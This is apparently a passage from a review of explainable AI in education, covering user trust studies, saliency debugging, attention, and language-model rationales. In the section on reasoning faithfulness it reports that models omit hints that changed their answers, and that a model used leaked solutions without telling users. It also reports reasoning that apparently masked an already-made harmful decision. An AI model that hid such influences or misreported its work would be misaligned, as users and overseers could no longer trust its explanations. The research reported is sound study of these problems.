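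There is much less evidence about what happens when people follow such advice. *KTCF* (2026), which generates counterfactuals for knowledge tracing, calls their use in education relatively underexplored. Cohausz did not try the framework on students and says its benefit to them is unknown. In a study from *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, participants compared feedback based on LIME, MC-LIME and CEM for six sampled students. Comparisons like this can show which feedback people prefer, but not whether it improves anyone's results.

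*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) examines an advising experiment at Georgia State University, where an algorithm can identify students at risk and a human adviser decides what to suggest. The advisers worked with risk predictions rather than counterfactuals, and the paper notes that research on how people interpret and use algorithmic recommendations is still limited.

A randomized trial could test all three claims. A university would give half its flagged students counterfactual advice and the other half an adviser's usual suggestions, then record who made the recommended change, whose prediction rose and who passed. If the counterfactual advice raised predictions but not the pass rate, it would have improved students' records without helping them learn.

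## What teachers and other users take from explanations

Trusting an explanation, understanding the model and making better decisions are separate outcomes, and evidence of one is weak evidence of the others. Suppose a chart correctly shows how heavily the school's software relies on students' enrolment dates. A teacher may not trust the chart. A teacher who trusts it may misread it and conclude that students who enrol late learn less. A teacher who understands that the software relies on something irrelevant may still follow its predictions when tired.

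Opinions about explanations are the easiest to study because researchers only have to ask. In *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard* (2025), 12 people with university teaching experience compared a plain dashboard with versions that added explanations by teachers or by a language model, then filled in questionnaires about trust and satisfaction. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, 114 university students rated how actionable mid-semester feedback was. These ratings don't show whether participants interpreted the explanations correctly.

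### Educators and a deliberately wrong chart

In *Trusting the Explainers*, Swamy, Du and colleagues (2023) asked university educators which explanations they trusted. Without telling the educators, the researchers included one explanation that they had deliberately corrupted.

The researchers began with nine EPFL courses, seven of them MOOCs and two flipped classrooms, where students watch the lectures online before coming to class. They grouped the courses into five pairs. Two pairs compared a MOOC with a flipped classroom, and the other three differed in number of quizzes, pass rate and language (English or French), respectively. For each course, the researchers used a neural network with 110 features per week to predict who would pass, then used LIME and SHAP to explain its predictions for 100 students.

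As in the team's earlier comparison of five explainers, the choice of method affected the result more than the choice of course. LIME's and SHAP's top-ten lists for the same course showed no strong similarity. For the pair of courses that differed in their number of quizzes, an early look at a quiz was a sign of passing in LIME's explanations and a sign of failing in SHAP's. LIME's default limit of ten features probably explains some of the disagreement, but not the opposite signs. However, each method gave similar explanations for the English and French versions of the course on African cities, as one would hope if students behaved alike in both.

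The researchers then interviewed 26 educators, using the first five interviews to improve the charts and questions and drawing their results from the other 21. Ten of these considered a functional programming course in its flipped and MOOC versions, and eleven considered MOOCs in numerical analysis and geomatics. The educators first picked the features they expected to signal success or failure. For each course, they then saw three unlabelled charts, all presented as coming from state-of-the-art methods, and chose the one they agreed with most. One chart came from LIME, another from SHAP. The third was a CEM explanation in which the researchers had switched the signs, so that behaviour pointing to a pass appeared to point to a fail.

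| Course | SHAP | LIME | Altered chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional programming, flipped | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Functional programming, MOOC | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, MOOC | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics, MOOC | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| All choices | 17 | 13 | 12 |

In the flipped course, 80% of educators trusted SHAP most. In the MOOC version of the same course, the largest share, 40%, most trusted the altered chart, which the researchers had designed to mislead. Across all four courses, educators chose the altered chart 12 times out of 42, compared with 14 expected by chance, so they were barely better at avoiding it than if they had picked at random.

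This doesn't prove that they made 12 mistakes. Nobody had tested whether LIME or SHAP was faithful to these networks, so the altered chart may not always have been the worst of the three. The altered chart may also have listed the right features with the wrong signs, and some educators may have been agreeing with the list of features.

Only three of the 21 chose the same method for both courses. Given the totals in the table, about four would have done so if each person's two choices had been unrelated. The researchers had shuffled the charts, so nobody could knowingly stay with one method, and a method might do well on one course and badly on another. Even so, the low number is a good reason not to choose a school's explainer by asking teachers which one they trust.

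Swamy and colleagues suggest that educators chose whichever chart best confirmed what they already believed, which would mean they were judging plausibility. The evidence for this is weak. The features they had picked beforehand matched their chosen chart in about 26% of cases, and without the same figure for the charts they rejected, it is hard to tell whether that is high or low.

The sample has limits too. The educators came from the researchers' own networks, and 81% were men. All taught technical subjects at universities, so they probably found the charts easier to read than most schoolteachers would. They were also judging averages for courses they didn't teach, and the researchers think explanations of individual students might work better.

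The paper also describes the second pair inconsistently. In its course data, numerical analysis has 9.14 quizzes per video and geomatics has 3.89, but the story for the interviews describes numerical analysis as the course with few quizzes. If the interviewers told it that way, eleven educators judged the charts against a false description of the courses.

### Course changes that the charts inspired

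At the end of each interview, the educators saw which features had gained or lost the most importance between their two courses, and said how they would use this information. Eighteen of the 21 (86%) suggested at least one change to a course. They proposed reordering the material, spreading problems more evenly over the weeks, shortening videos and sending reminders.

This is a success if the aim was to get educators thinking about their courses, but it is weak evidence that the explanations were informative, because shorter videos and timely reminders would suit almost any online course. The study had no comparison group that saw a random list of features or no list at all, and experienced teachers might have produced just as many ideas in either case. Nobody tried out the changes.

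Some of the ideas also rested on a misreading. One chart listed the time students needed per correct quiz answer, towards the end of the course, as an important indicator of failure. Educators often reasoned that answers were taking longer by then because the quizzes had become hard too quickly. But an importance score shows only that the network used the feature, not whether the times went up, which anyone could check in the course logs. Swamy and colleagues report that participants found this limit hard to understand. The 86% is therefore also a warning, since people who can't tell a good chart from a spoiled one can still base a plan on either.

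### Data scientists misread them too

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied people who build models for a living. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset, a trained model and a tool for explaining it. Five used SHAP, and six used a tool for models that are interpretable by design. The model used 1994 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made predicted income spike at that age.

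The questions gave participants a chance to notice six kinds of problem. They noticed 2.5 on average, counting any sign of confusion or suspicion. Ten of the 11 doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, but only four questioned the spike at 38, and only one noticed that three job categories were the same category under different names. Even so, they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

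Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw these charts had less confidence in the model, but they were no less confident in the explanations and no less willing to deploy the model. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds leaned towards deployment.

Few participants understood what they were shown. When asked what the score axis meant in a chart for a single prediction, 5.6% described it accurately and 54.6% showed no understanding, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions. In the smaller study, several people said they trusted the tools partly because the tools were public and popular.

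The survey couldn't reproduce working conditions, because participants saw the results of somebody else's exploration of the data and nothing depended on their answers. Participants with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. Training may therefore help, although teachers are unlikely to get years of it.

### Finding a model's faults

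Developers often use explanations to find out whether something is wrong with a model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, had 54 people act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, the predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend selling the model. One model was sound and the rest had different faults. These are the median ratings for three of the five conditions:

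| Model | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, the one whose top layer had random weights, and the one tested on breeds it hadn't been trained on, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They hardly used the maps. When the model relied on the background, most people noticed that the map didn't highlight what they expected, but this was apparently not enough to make them reject the model. Ratings fell by two points with plain gradients and SmoothGrad but not at all with integrated gradients, and some people still recommended the model.

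In that case the maps did contain the necessary information. In a related experiment, Adebayo and colleagues placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, and the network learned to classify the backgrounds even without an animal. The maps from all 15 methods they scored put weight on the background. But for mislabelled training images, the maps looked much the same whether the network had learned the right label or the wrong one (similarity 0.73 to 0.99), so no reader could have found the fault from them.

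The researchers point out that people may have relied on the predicted labels because they knew something about dogs. A teacher can't judge predictions of student success in the same way, since nobody knows in September who will fail in June. This makes the explanation more important, and the teacher is probably less likely to catch a fault.

In real debugging, the developer usually doesn't know what fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a misleading signal in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. The signal, which was a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background, always went with one class. In one version, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty had the tag. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them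 into that class.

The saliency maps worked fairly well for someone who already suspected the tag and chose X-rays that contained it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81. But the maps also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not use it, with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the ideal map slightly better for a model that did not use the tag (0.76) than for one that depended on it (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the tag. The methods also did poorly at revealing the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

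Images without the tag contain nothing suspicious to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and sound models on such images and concluded that the maps would not alert anyone. But for three of the four methods, the similarity between the two models' maps on hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39, which they class as weak, so the maps did differ. A developer could see this only by comparing the maps with those of a sound model, and the difference wouldn't identify the fault.

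They then tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Some learned in advance which misleading signals to look out for, and the rest didn't. The explanations were SmoothGrad maps, lists of the most influential training images, or TCAV, which measures how far a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes. A control group saw only predictions. On the same five-point scale, the median ratings for the faulty model were:

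| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 |

People who saw explanations were one point more cautious than people who didn't, so the explanations had some effect. Part of this effect was general wariness, since people who saw influential training images also gave the sound model a 3. Only people who had been warned and used TCAV decided against the faulty model. TCAV tests for a concept only if the user thinks to supply it.

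These tools are better for confirming a suspicion than for raising one. Student records are more likely than images to raise one, because their features have names. An enrolment date at the top of a list would probably strike a teacher as odd, just as "Posting" and "Host" stood out in LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier. But a model could also learn something without a name, such as a pattern of clicks that only one campus's software produces, and a list of 420 scores would then look ordinary.

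### Following advice that comes with reasons

People can follow an AI's advice when it is wrong (over-reliance) or reject it when it is right (under-reliance). A good explanation would reduce both errors by helping people tell whether the advice is right.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, tested this with 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective, meaning, for instance, that it credited effort rather than ability. They judged 20 examples without help and 20 under each of four kinds of help from the language model GPT-4: its verdict alone, or its verdict with written reasons, highlighted words or both. The experiment fixed GPT-4's verdicts so that 16 of every 20 were right. The tutors' results show what the written reasons did:

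| Help | Overall accuracy | Errors when GPT-4 was wrong | Errors when GPT-4 was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 51.6% | 25.1% |
| Verdict | 70.3% | 66.0% | 20.6% |
| Verdict and reasons | 72.6% | 75.0% | 15.6% |

Across both groups, written reasons made people significantly more likely to agree with GPT-4, both when it was wrong (more over-reliance) and when it was right (less under-reliance). Because GPT-4 was right four times out of five, accuracy rose slightly, but not significantly. If the tutors' errors had shifted by the same amounts with an AI that was right only 60% of the time, the reasons would have lowered their accuracy. Highlighting had no significant effect on either kind of error. All the explanations took extra time. Tutors spent about 10 seconds on each example with reasons, compared with 6 seconds with the verdict alone.

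The panel members did better than the tutors overall, simply because they followed GPT-4 more often. No group matched the 80% that GPT-4 would have scored alone. The experiment may exaggerate how readily people follow an AI, since Chen and colleagues made sure GPT-4's first five suggestions were always right. Each person also saw only four wrong verdicts with each kind of help.

An explanation can't prevent over-reliance if users don't read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people without expertise in student support predicted which Portuguese university students would drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a prediction, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final prediction. Most were also given an explanation of which features had influenced the suggestion, as highlighting, text or a bar chart.

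Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, close to the AI's own 73%. The improvement could come entirely from the AI's suggestions, because the figure includes 72 people who saw no explanations. To test attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling the reader to choose the wrong answer. Of those who saw that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

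The AI had agreed with the first choice of everyone who took the attention test, and people generally spent only about half as long on their final choice when it agreed with them. Spillner and colleagues wonder whether people read explanations closely only when they hope to learn something new. Reading this way would save time for someone paid to complete 15 tasks. In a school, it would mean that a teacher who shared a model's bias about a student could accept its output without examining the reasons for it.

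Trust predicts reliance only roughly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they were willing to rely on the AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (0.425). *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study of only eight students, found that they trusted human experts more but relied more on AI, because it was always available and they could ask it anonymously. The stakes also matter. Some students in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) were happy to have an automatic grader for practice but wanted a person to check real grades.

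*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also distinguishes between the AI's explanation and the evidence behind it. People who used the explanations tended to be more willing to rely on the AI, while people who used the evidence tended to be less willing. One of them said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." The effects were small, and the distrust probably came before the checking. Still, a school that wants teachers to question its software should give them something to check the explanation against, such as the student's work.

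### When prompting reflection is enough

The best recent result for explained AI in teaching comes from *Beyond Scores* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a platform for trainee teachers built around a model that estimates which skills a student has mastered. The platform shows how the student's answers led to the diagnosis, and the teacher can ask why the model reached that diagnosis instead of another and what would have changed it. In a controlled study with 21 trainees, these explanations were associated with more accurate judgements of students. In interviews, the trainees said they relied less on scores and more on evidence.

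This is better evidence than a satisfaction rating because the researchers measured errors. But the study was small and lasted one session, and Wei and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. The benefit may also have come from looking closely at a student's answers, which a teacher can do without a model. Padi and colleagues write that nobody has yet tested whether instructors read SHAP explanations of knowledge tracing correctly or whether acting on them improves learning.

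Results like these support one reply to much of the criticism of post-hoc methods, which is that an explanation may not have to be faithful to be useful, as long as it makes a teacher stop and think. A chart that wrongly attributes a prediction to late quiz attempts might still lead a teacher to look at the quizzes and find that one is badly worded.

A rough explanation seems good enough when it only suggests where to look, the person then checks other evidence, and a false lead does little harm. Planning next year's course and doing an early check for unfairness can both meet these conditions. *On the Explanation of AI-based Student Success Prediction* (Afrin, Hamilton and Thevathyan, 2022) used SHAP on a model that predicted the exam marks of 505 students, and found that age and gender ranked just behind previous grades. The exact SHAP scores hardly mattered, because the question was whether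 the model should use gender at all, and a developer could investigate that by retraining the model without it. A list of the model's inputs would have raised the same question, although SHAP suggested that gender's role wasn't minor.

An explanation that justifies a decision about somebody has to do more than prompt reflection. A student appealing against a place on a remedial course needs to know what information the software actually used, and so does a teacher deciding whether to believe a prediction.

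Even for brainstorming, there are simpler prompts than an unfaithful chart, such as a one-page list of common reasons why students fail, written by an experienced colleague. Until someone compares the two, there is little reason to think that teachers would get better ideas from the chart.

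## Explaining language models with word scores and written reasons

Most of the student models discussed so far use tables of activity records, but an automatic essay grader takes text as input. The same explanation methods work on text if the features are words or sentences. LIME and SHAP remove or mask parts of the text, and gradient methods use the numbers that represent each word inside the model. Text models also offer two other kinds of explanation. Many compute attention weights, which people sometimes read as importance scores, and large language models can write out reasons for their answers.

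### Scores for words

Several of the problems described earlier also affect explanations of language models. For example, an essay with random words missing is an off-distribution input. Scores for single words also hide the effect of combinations. Suppose a model rates how positive a teacher's comment is, and outputs 0 for a blank comment, −0.1 for "not", −0.6 for "bad" and +0.3 for "not bad". The Shapley values are +0.4 for "not" and −0.1 for "bad". They add up to the model's output of +0.3, but neither value shows that the positive rating comes from the two words together.

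Different methods also still disagree. *Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) compared SHAP with integrated gradients on a toxic-language classifier, using selected comments from news websites. SHAP concentrated the credit on explicit insults, while integrated gradients spread it more widely. For one harmless comment, the three highest-scoring words under integrated gradients were "away", "war" and "to", which would not help a moderator much.

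An explanation method may also give higher scores to words in certain positions in a text, whatever those words mean. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this on artificial sequences of 20 tokens (words or punctuation marks) with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another used only full stops and commas, and the third used a different punctuation mark in every position. They trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, ten times each. They used six methods to pick the most important token in each test sequence: LIME, a version of SHAP, plain gradients, integrated gradients, and the two gradient methods multiplied by the input.

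A method with no preferences should pick every position about equally often. Kamp and colleagues measured how far each method departed from an even spread using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when the spread is even. Plain gradients had the strongest position preference in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. On the full stops and commas they scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where they strongly favoured the start of the sequence. Integrated gradients scored only 0.11 and 0.16, but with ModernBERT they favoured full stops over commas. Overall, explanations of ModernBERT tended to show weaker position preferences than explanations of BERT, but stronger preferences for particular tokens.

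Kamp and colleagues argue that some of this bias must come from the methods, because different methods gave different results for the same model. That is probably right for the most extreme cases, but the output of a model trained on random labels may really be more sensitive to the first token. The experiment also required every method to pick a most important token, even if no token mattered much. Two standard faithfulness measures, which remove either the chosen token or everything else, were close to zero for all six methods, so they did not reveal the problem with plain gradients.

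In a second experiment, the researchers joined three real sentences in all six possible orders, and the models learned to tell almost perfectly whether the text described causes. Each sentence appeared equally often in each position, but explanations of BERT tended to give more weight to the last one. Again, this may be because BERT itself relies more on the end of a text. A teacher who sees the conclusion highlighted in every essay likewise can't tell whether the grader or the explanation method is responsible. Having the grader mark the essay again with its paragraphs in a different order would be more informative than looking at more highlights.

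### The debate about attention

When a language model processes a text, it repeatedly computes weighted averages of the numbers that represent the tokens. The attention weights determine how much each token counts in an average. They are part of the model's own computation and take no extra work to obtain, so researchers often displayed them as explanations.

In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued against this in *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. For example, if two sentences in an essay have identical representations, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give exactly the same average as 0.2 and 0.8, but a chart of the weights would highlight a different sentence in each case.

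Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each case, so the weights did not come from a model that had learned to use them. They also argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Neither paper justifies reading a single attention chart as a list of causes. Kamp and colleagues also cite later work that found large language models put heavy attention on the first tokens of a text, regardless of what those tokens mean.

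### SHAP and model-chosen sentences for teaching quality

Researchers now more often use deletion tests to judge importance. *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) applies them to transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. The data contained 6,005 segments of 15 minutes, and an expert had rated the quality of the teacher's feedback in each from 1 to 7.

The researchers fine-tuned eight smaller language models on these ratings and used SHAP to score every sentence. They also gave nine large language models, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, a few examples and had them rate the segments without further training. In a separate prompt, they then asked each large model for the ten sentences that had most influenced the score. The study calls these lists rationales, though they contain only sentence numbers, with no written arguments.

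The researchers removed the ten sentences one by one and had the same model rerate the segment after each removal. The table shows how far the rating fell for four of the models. A negative number means the rating rose.

| Model | Sentences chosen by | First sentence removed | All ten removed | Ten random sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.080 | 0.329 | 0.082 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.009 | 0.049 | −0.064 |
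| Llama 3.1 8B | the model | −0.017 | 0.174 | −0.076 |
| Qwen3 235B | the model | 0.031 | 0.388 | −0.036 |

Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful. Its advantage is clearer in the order of the sentences than in the total effect of removing them. Removing all ten sentences lowered the rating by an average of 0.18 points for the fine-tuned models and 0.17 for the large ones. But with SHAP, the first removal usually had the largest effect, as it should. For Qwen3 235B, the tenth had the largest effect, and for five of the nine large models, removing the supposedly most important sentence slightly raised the rating.

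SHAP also did better when the researchers exchanged lists between models. Removing the sentences the large models had chosen hardly affected the fine-tuned models, which is unsurprising because SHAP had queried the fine-tuned models directly and the large models had not. It is more telling that removing the top sentence SHAP had found for a fine-tuned model often caused a large immediate change in a large model's rating, even though SHAP had never examined that large model.

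On average, the two kinds of list shared only one or two of their ten sentences. In the published samples, the large models' choices tend to look more like evidence about feedback, such as "You think it's not a polygon because it has a curved side," while SHAP's choices include "635." and "1, 2, 3." But nobody asked teachers or raters to judge the lists, so the study does not show which would be more useful to them.

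SHAP's odd results may accurately describe poor models. Giving every segment the same middling rating would produce an average error of 0.96 points. The best fine-tuned model only matched this, and the best large model had an error of 1.02.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the large models. The second prompt described the score as an expert's, although a model had produced it, so the large models were explaining a score presented as someone else's judgement. The result is good evidence against using such lists to explain a grader's marks, but weaker evidence about how well a model can report its own reasoning.

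### Reasons written before and after an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. If a model used as a grader writes "14 out of 20" and then gives its reasons, those reasons cannot have affected the mark. They resemble a post-hoc explanation, except that the model being explained also writes it. If the reasoning comes first, it can affect the mark, so asking for it may change the result.

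Reasoning written before an answer may still have little influence on it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut Claude's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. If an AI grader gives the same mark after someone fills its reasoning with errors, that reasoning probably did not determine the mark.

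*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues more generally that language models lack access to the internal processes that generate their outputs, so their explanations are unlikely to be genuine introspection. Explanations can also sound coherent when they justify a wrong answer. However, experiments testing whether models have any useful knowledge of themselves have had more mixed results than this argument suggests.

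### Whether the reasoning mentions what changed the answer

In a 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

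Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and had no clear relation to model size. Models acknowledged a hint from an unauthorized answer key 79.4% of the time, but a false reminder of their own earlier answer 35.5% of the time.

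These figures depend heavily on how researchers count. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in this study, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference. For hints that cited a professor, one automated procedure put the rate at 97.3% and another at 53.9%. The first counted any mention of the professor's opinion, while the second checked whether the reasoning relied on it.

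The answer shown to the user may reveal much less than the model's reasoning. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint in some way, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Whatever the reason for the omission, a student who reads only the final answer won't learn about the hint.

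*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching the reasoning for mentions of the hint can mislead because a model may mention a hint without using it. The objection is fair for incomplete explanations, since a hint might lead a model to look for arguments for answer B, and the arguments it writes down might then contribute to its choice. But readers still can't learn from those arguments whether the model would have chosen B without the hint.

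Newer models still leave important influences out of their explanations. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes coding tasks in which the files contained the solution. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user. The sample was small, and the test examined the final message, not the reasoning. Still, it measured something close to what a teacher would want to know about an AI tutor, which is whether it says when it has copied from an answer key.

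Anthropic also used a second model to translate internal activity from an early version of Mythos 5.1 into words. In some cases, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, while the translation suggested that the model had already decided to take it. Monitoring had flagged the behaviour in most of the transcripts as concerning, so these cases don't measure how common the problem is. The translations are also explanations and could be wrong, but they show why the reasoning before an answer may not be what produced it.

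### Whether written reasons help people predict a model

The best evidence in favour of written reasons comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). They tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will do in a similar case. Their test resembles the simulation tests that Pinto and Paquette recommend, but the observers are language models.

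A model might, for example, judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. The observer then sees a second patient who differs in at most two features, and predicts the model's answer once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues measure how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

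If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it adds 6 of the 20 missing percentage points, so the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is 0.3.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain was between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some useful information about themselves, which weakens the argument that self-explanations are just plausible stories.

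But between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, its answer was to swerve, although anyone who believed the stated principle would have expected it to let the car continue.

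Explanations came before the answer in some trials and after it in others, so the main result doesn't show which order is better. The gains were similar when the observers read the models' reasoning instead of the explanations written for users. An explanation can also predict a model's answers without giving their real cause, as with the earlier rule about downloaded worksheets.

### AI graders and tutors that explain their marks

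A grader's comment usually contains two claims, one about the essay and one about why the grader gave the mark. For example, a grader might write, "You lost three marks because the second paragraph has no evidence." The student can check whether the paragraph has evidence by reading it. If it has none, the comment is useful feedback even if the grader took off the marks for another reason. The student cannot confirm the grader's reason by rereading the essay, and that reason matters when the student appeals against the mark or suspects that the grader responded to a name or a dialect.

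*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) found that models such as GPT-4o gave reasons close in meaning to those of human raters, and took this as support for using them in automated scoring. The similarity shows that the reasons are plausible, but not that they reflect how the model produced the mark, because a model trained on many marked essays could write such reasons for almost any mark.

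Feedback that lists separate reasons for grammar, vocabulary and structure may also suggest more separate judgements than the grader made. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) looked for such judgements inside 25 small language models that scored answers from a Taiwanese English test. They had another model spoil good answers on one criterion at a time, such as grammar, and recorded how the scoring models' internal activity changed. They then subtracted that change from the models' activity while the models scored the spoiled answers.

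Most criteria acted on one overall score. If they had worked separately, a grammar correction should have helped an answer with spoiled grammar much more than a vocabulary correction did. But the matching correction raised the score by only 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one, less than 2% of the matching correction's effect.

This finding is a reason to check commercial graders, but not proof that they work the same way. The models tested had no training in following instructions, and their scores agreed only modestly with human scores (the median correlation was 0.41). Huang and colleagues point out that human markers let a general impression influence their marks for separate criteria, so the models may have learned this from people.

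A school can test a model's explanation of a mark without access to the model's internals. If the explanation lists poor grammar as a reason for a low mark, someone can correct only the grammar and resubmit the essay to see whether the mark changes. To look for influences missing from the explanation, the school can change the student's name, add a remark that another teacher liked the essay, or reorder the criteria. Marks can vary between runs, so each version needs several runs. These altered essays are more realistic than the mixed records that SHAP creates, because a person can make sure each one still reads like a student's work.

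Such tests show how a grader behaves across a set of essays, but they could still miss a misleading reason given to one student. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) calls for every score to be traceable to explicit criteria and leaves final decisions to the instructor. When a student appeals, the instructor should mark the work before reading the AI's reasons, because written reasons made tutors in the earlier experiment more likely to accept GPT-4's incorrect verdicts.

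## The argument for models that are interpretable by design

A school would not need to test explanations for hidden errors if people could read its model directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the best-known case for such models. The argument has four steps:

1. An explanation that is simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere.
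2. High-stakes decisions cannot tolerate such errors.
3. An interpretable model of similar accuracy usually exists.
4. Organizations should therefore use the interpretable model.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a secret risk score with more than 130 inputs that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. A list of three rules predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS on records from one Florida county. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can see that the first rule depends on sex and object to it.

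The COMPAS example is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that its documentation suggests people could interpret the model if the company published it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that three rules could replace a deep neural network.

### Whether a simpler explanation must be wrong

Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell when it is wrong can't trust it in any given case.

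This is true of explanations meant to substitute for the model, but many explanations only state a fact about it. The statement "Solving the quizzes would raise this student's prediction from 0.2 to 0.6" is true of the invented quiz-and-video model, even though it leaves out most of what the model does. A correctly computed Shapley value is also a fact about the model, although people may misread it.

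A school can also check whether a student falls in the 10% by running the stand-in and the model on that student and comparing their predictions. The harder problem is that the two may agree for different reasons. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that race correlates with age and criminal history, so a stand-in can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS never does. Rudin proposes calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, which comes close to accepting that a partial summary can be useful under the right label.

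The position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) states the first step more carefully. It says that a stand-in that differs from the model is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Most explanations a school could get today are better described as having unknown faithfulness.

### How much error a decision can tolerate

The second step depends on what the explanation is for. If one explanation in ten is wrong, a developer looking for faults will waste some time on false leads, which is usually acceptable. Afroogh and colleagues also distinguish debugging from winning users' trust, and consider explanation tools useful for debugging.

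Rudin objects that a developer who adds an explanation to a black box has two models to troubleshoot. But Rudin also writes that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed that an X-ray network relied on the word "portable", which indicated the type of scanner. That seems too optimistic, since the saliency maps that Adebayo and colleagues tested mainly helped people who already suspected that a model relied on a hospital tag.

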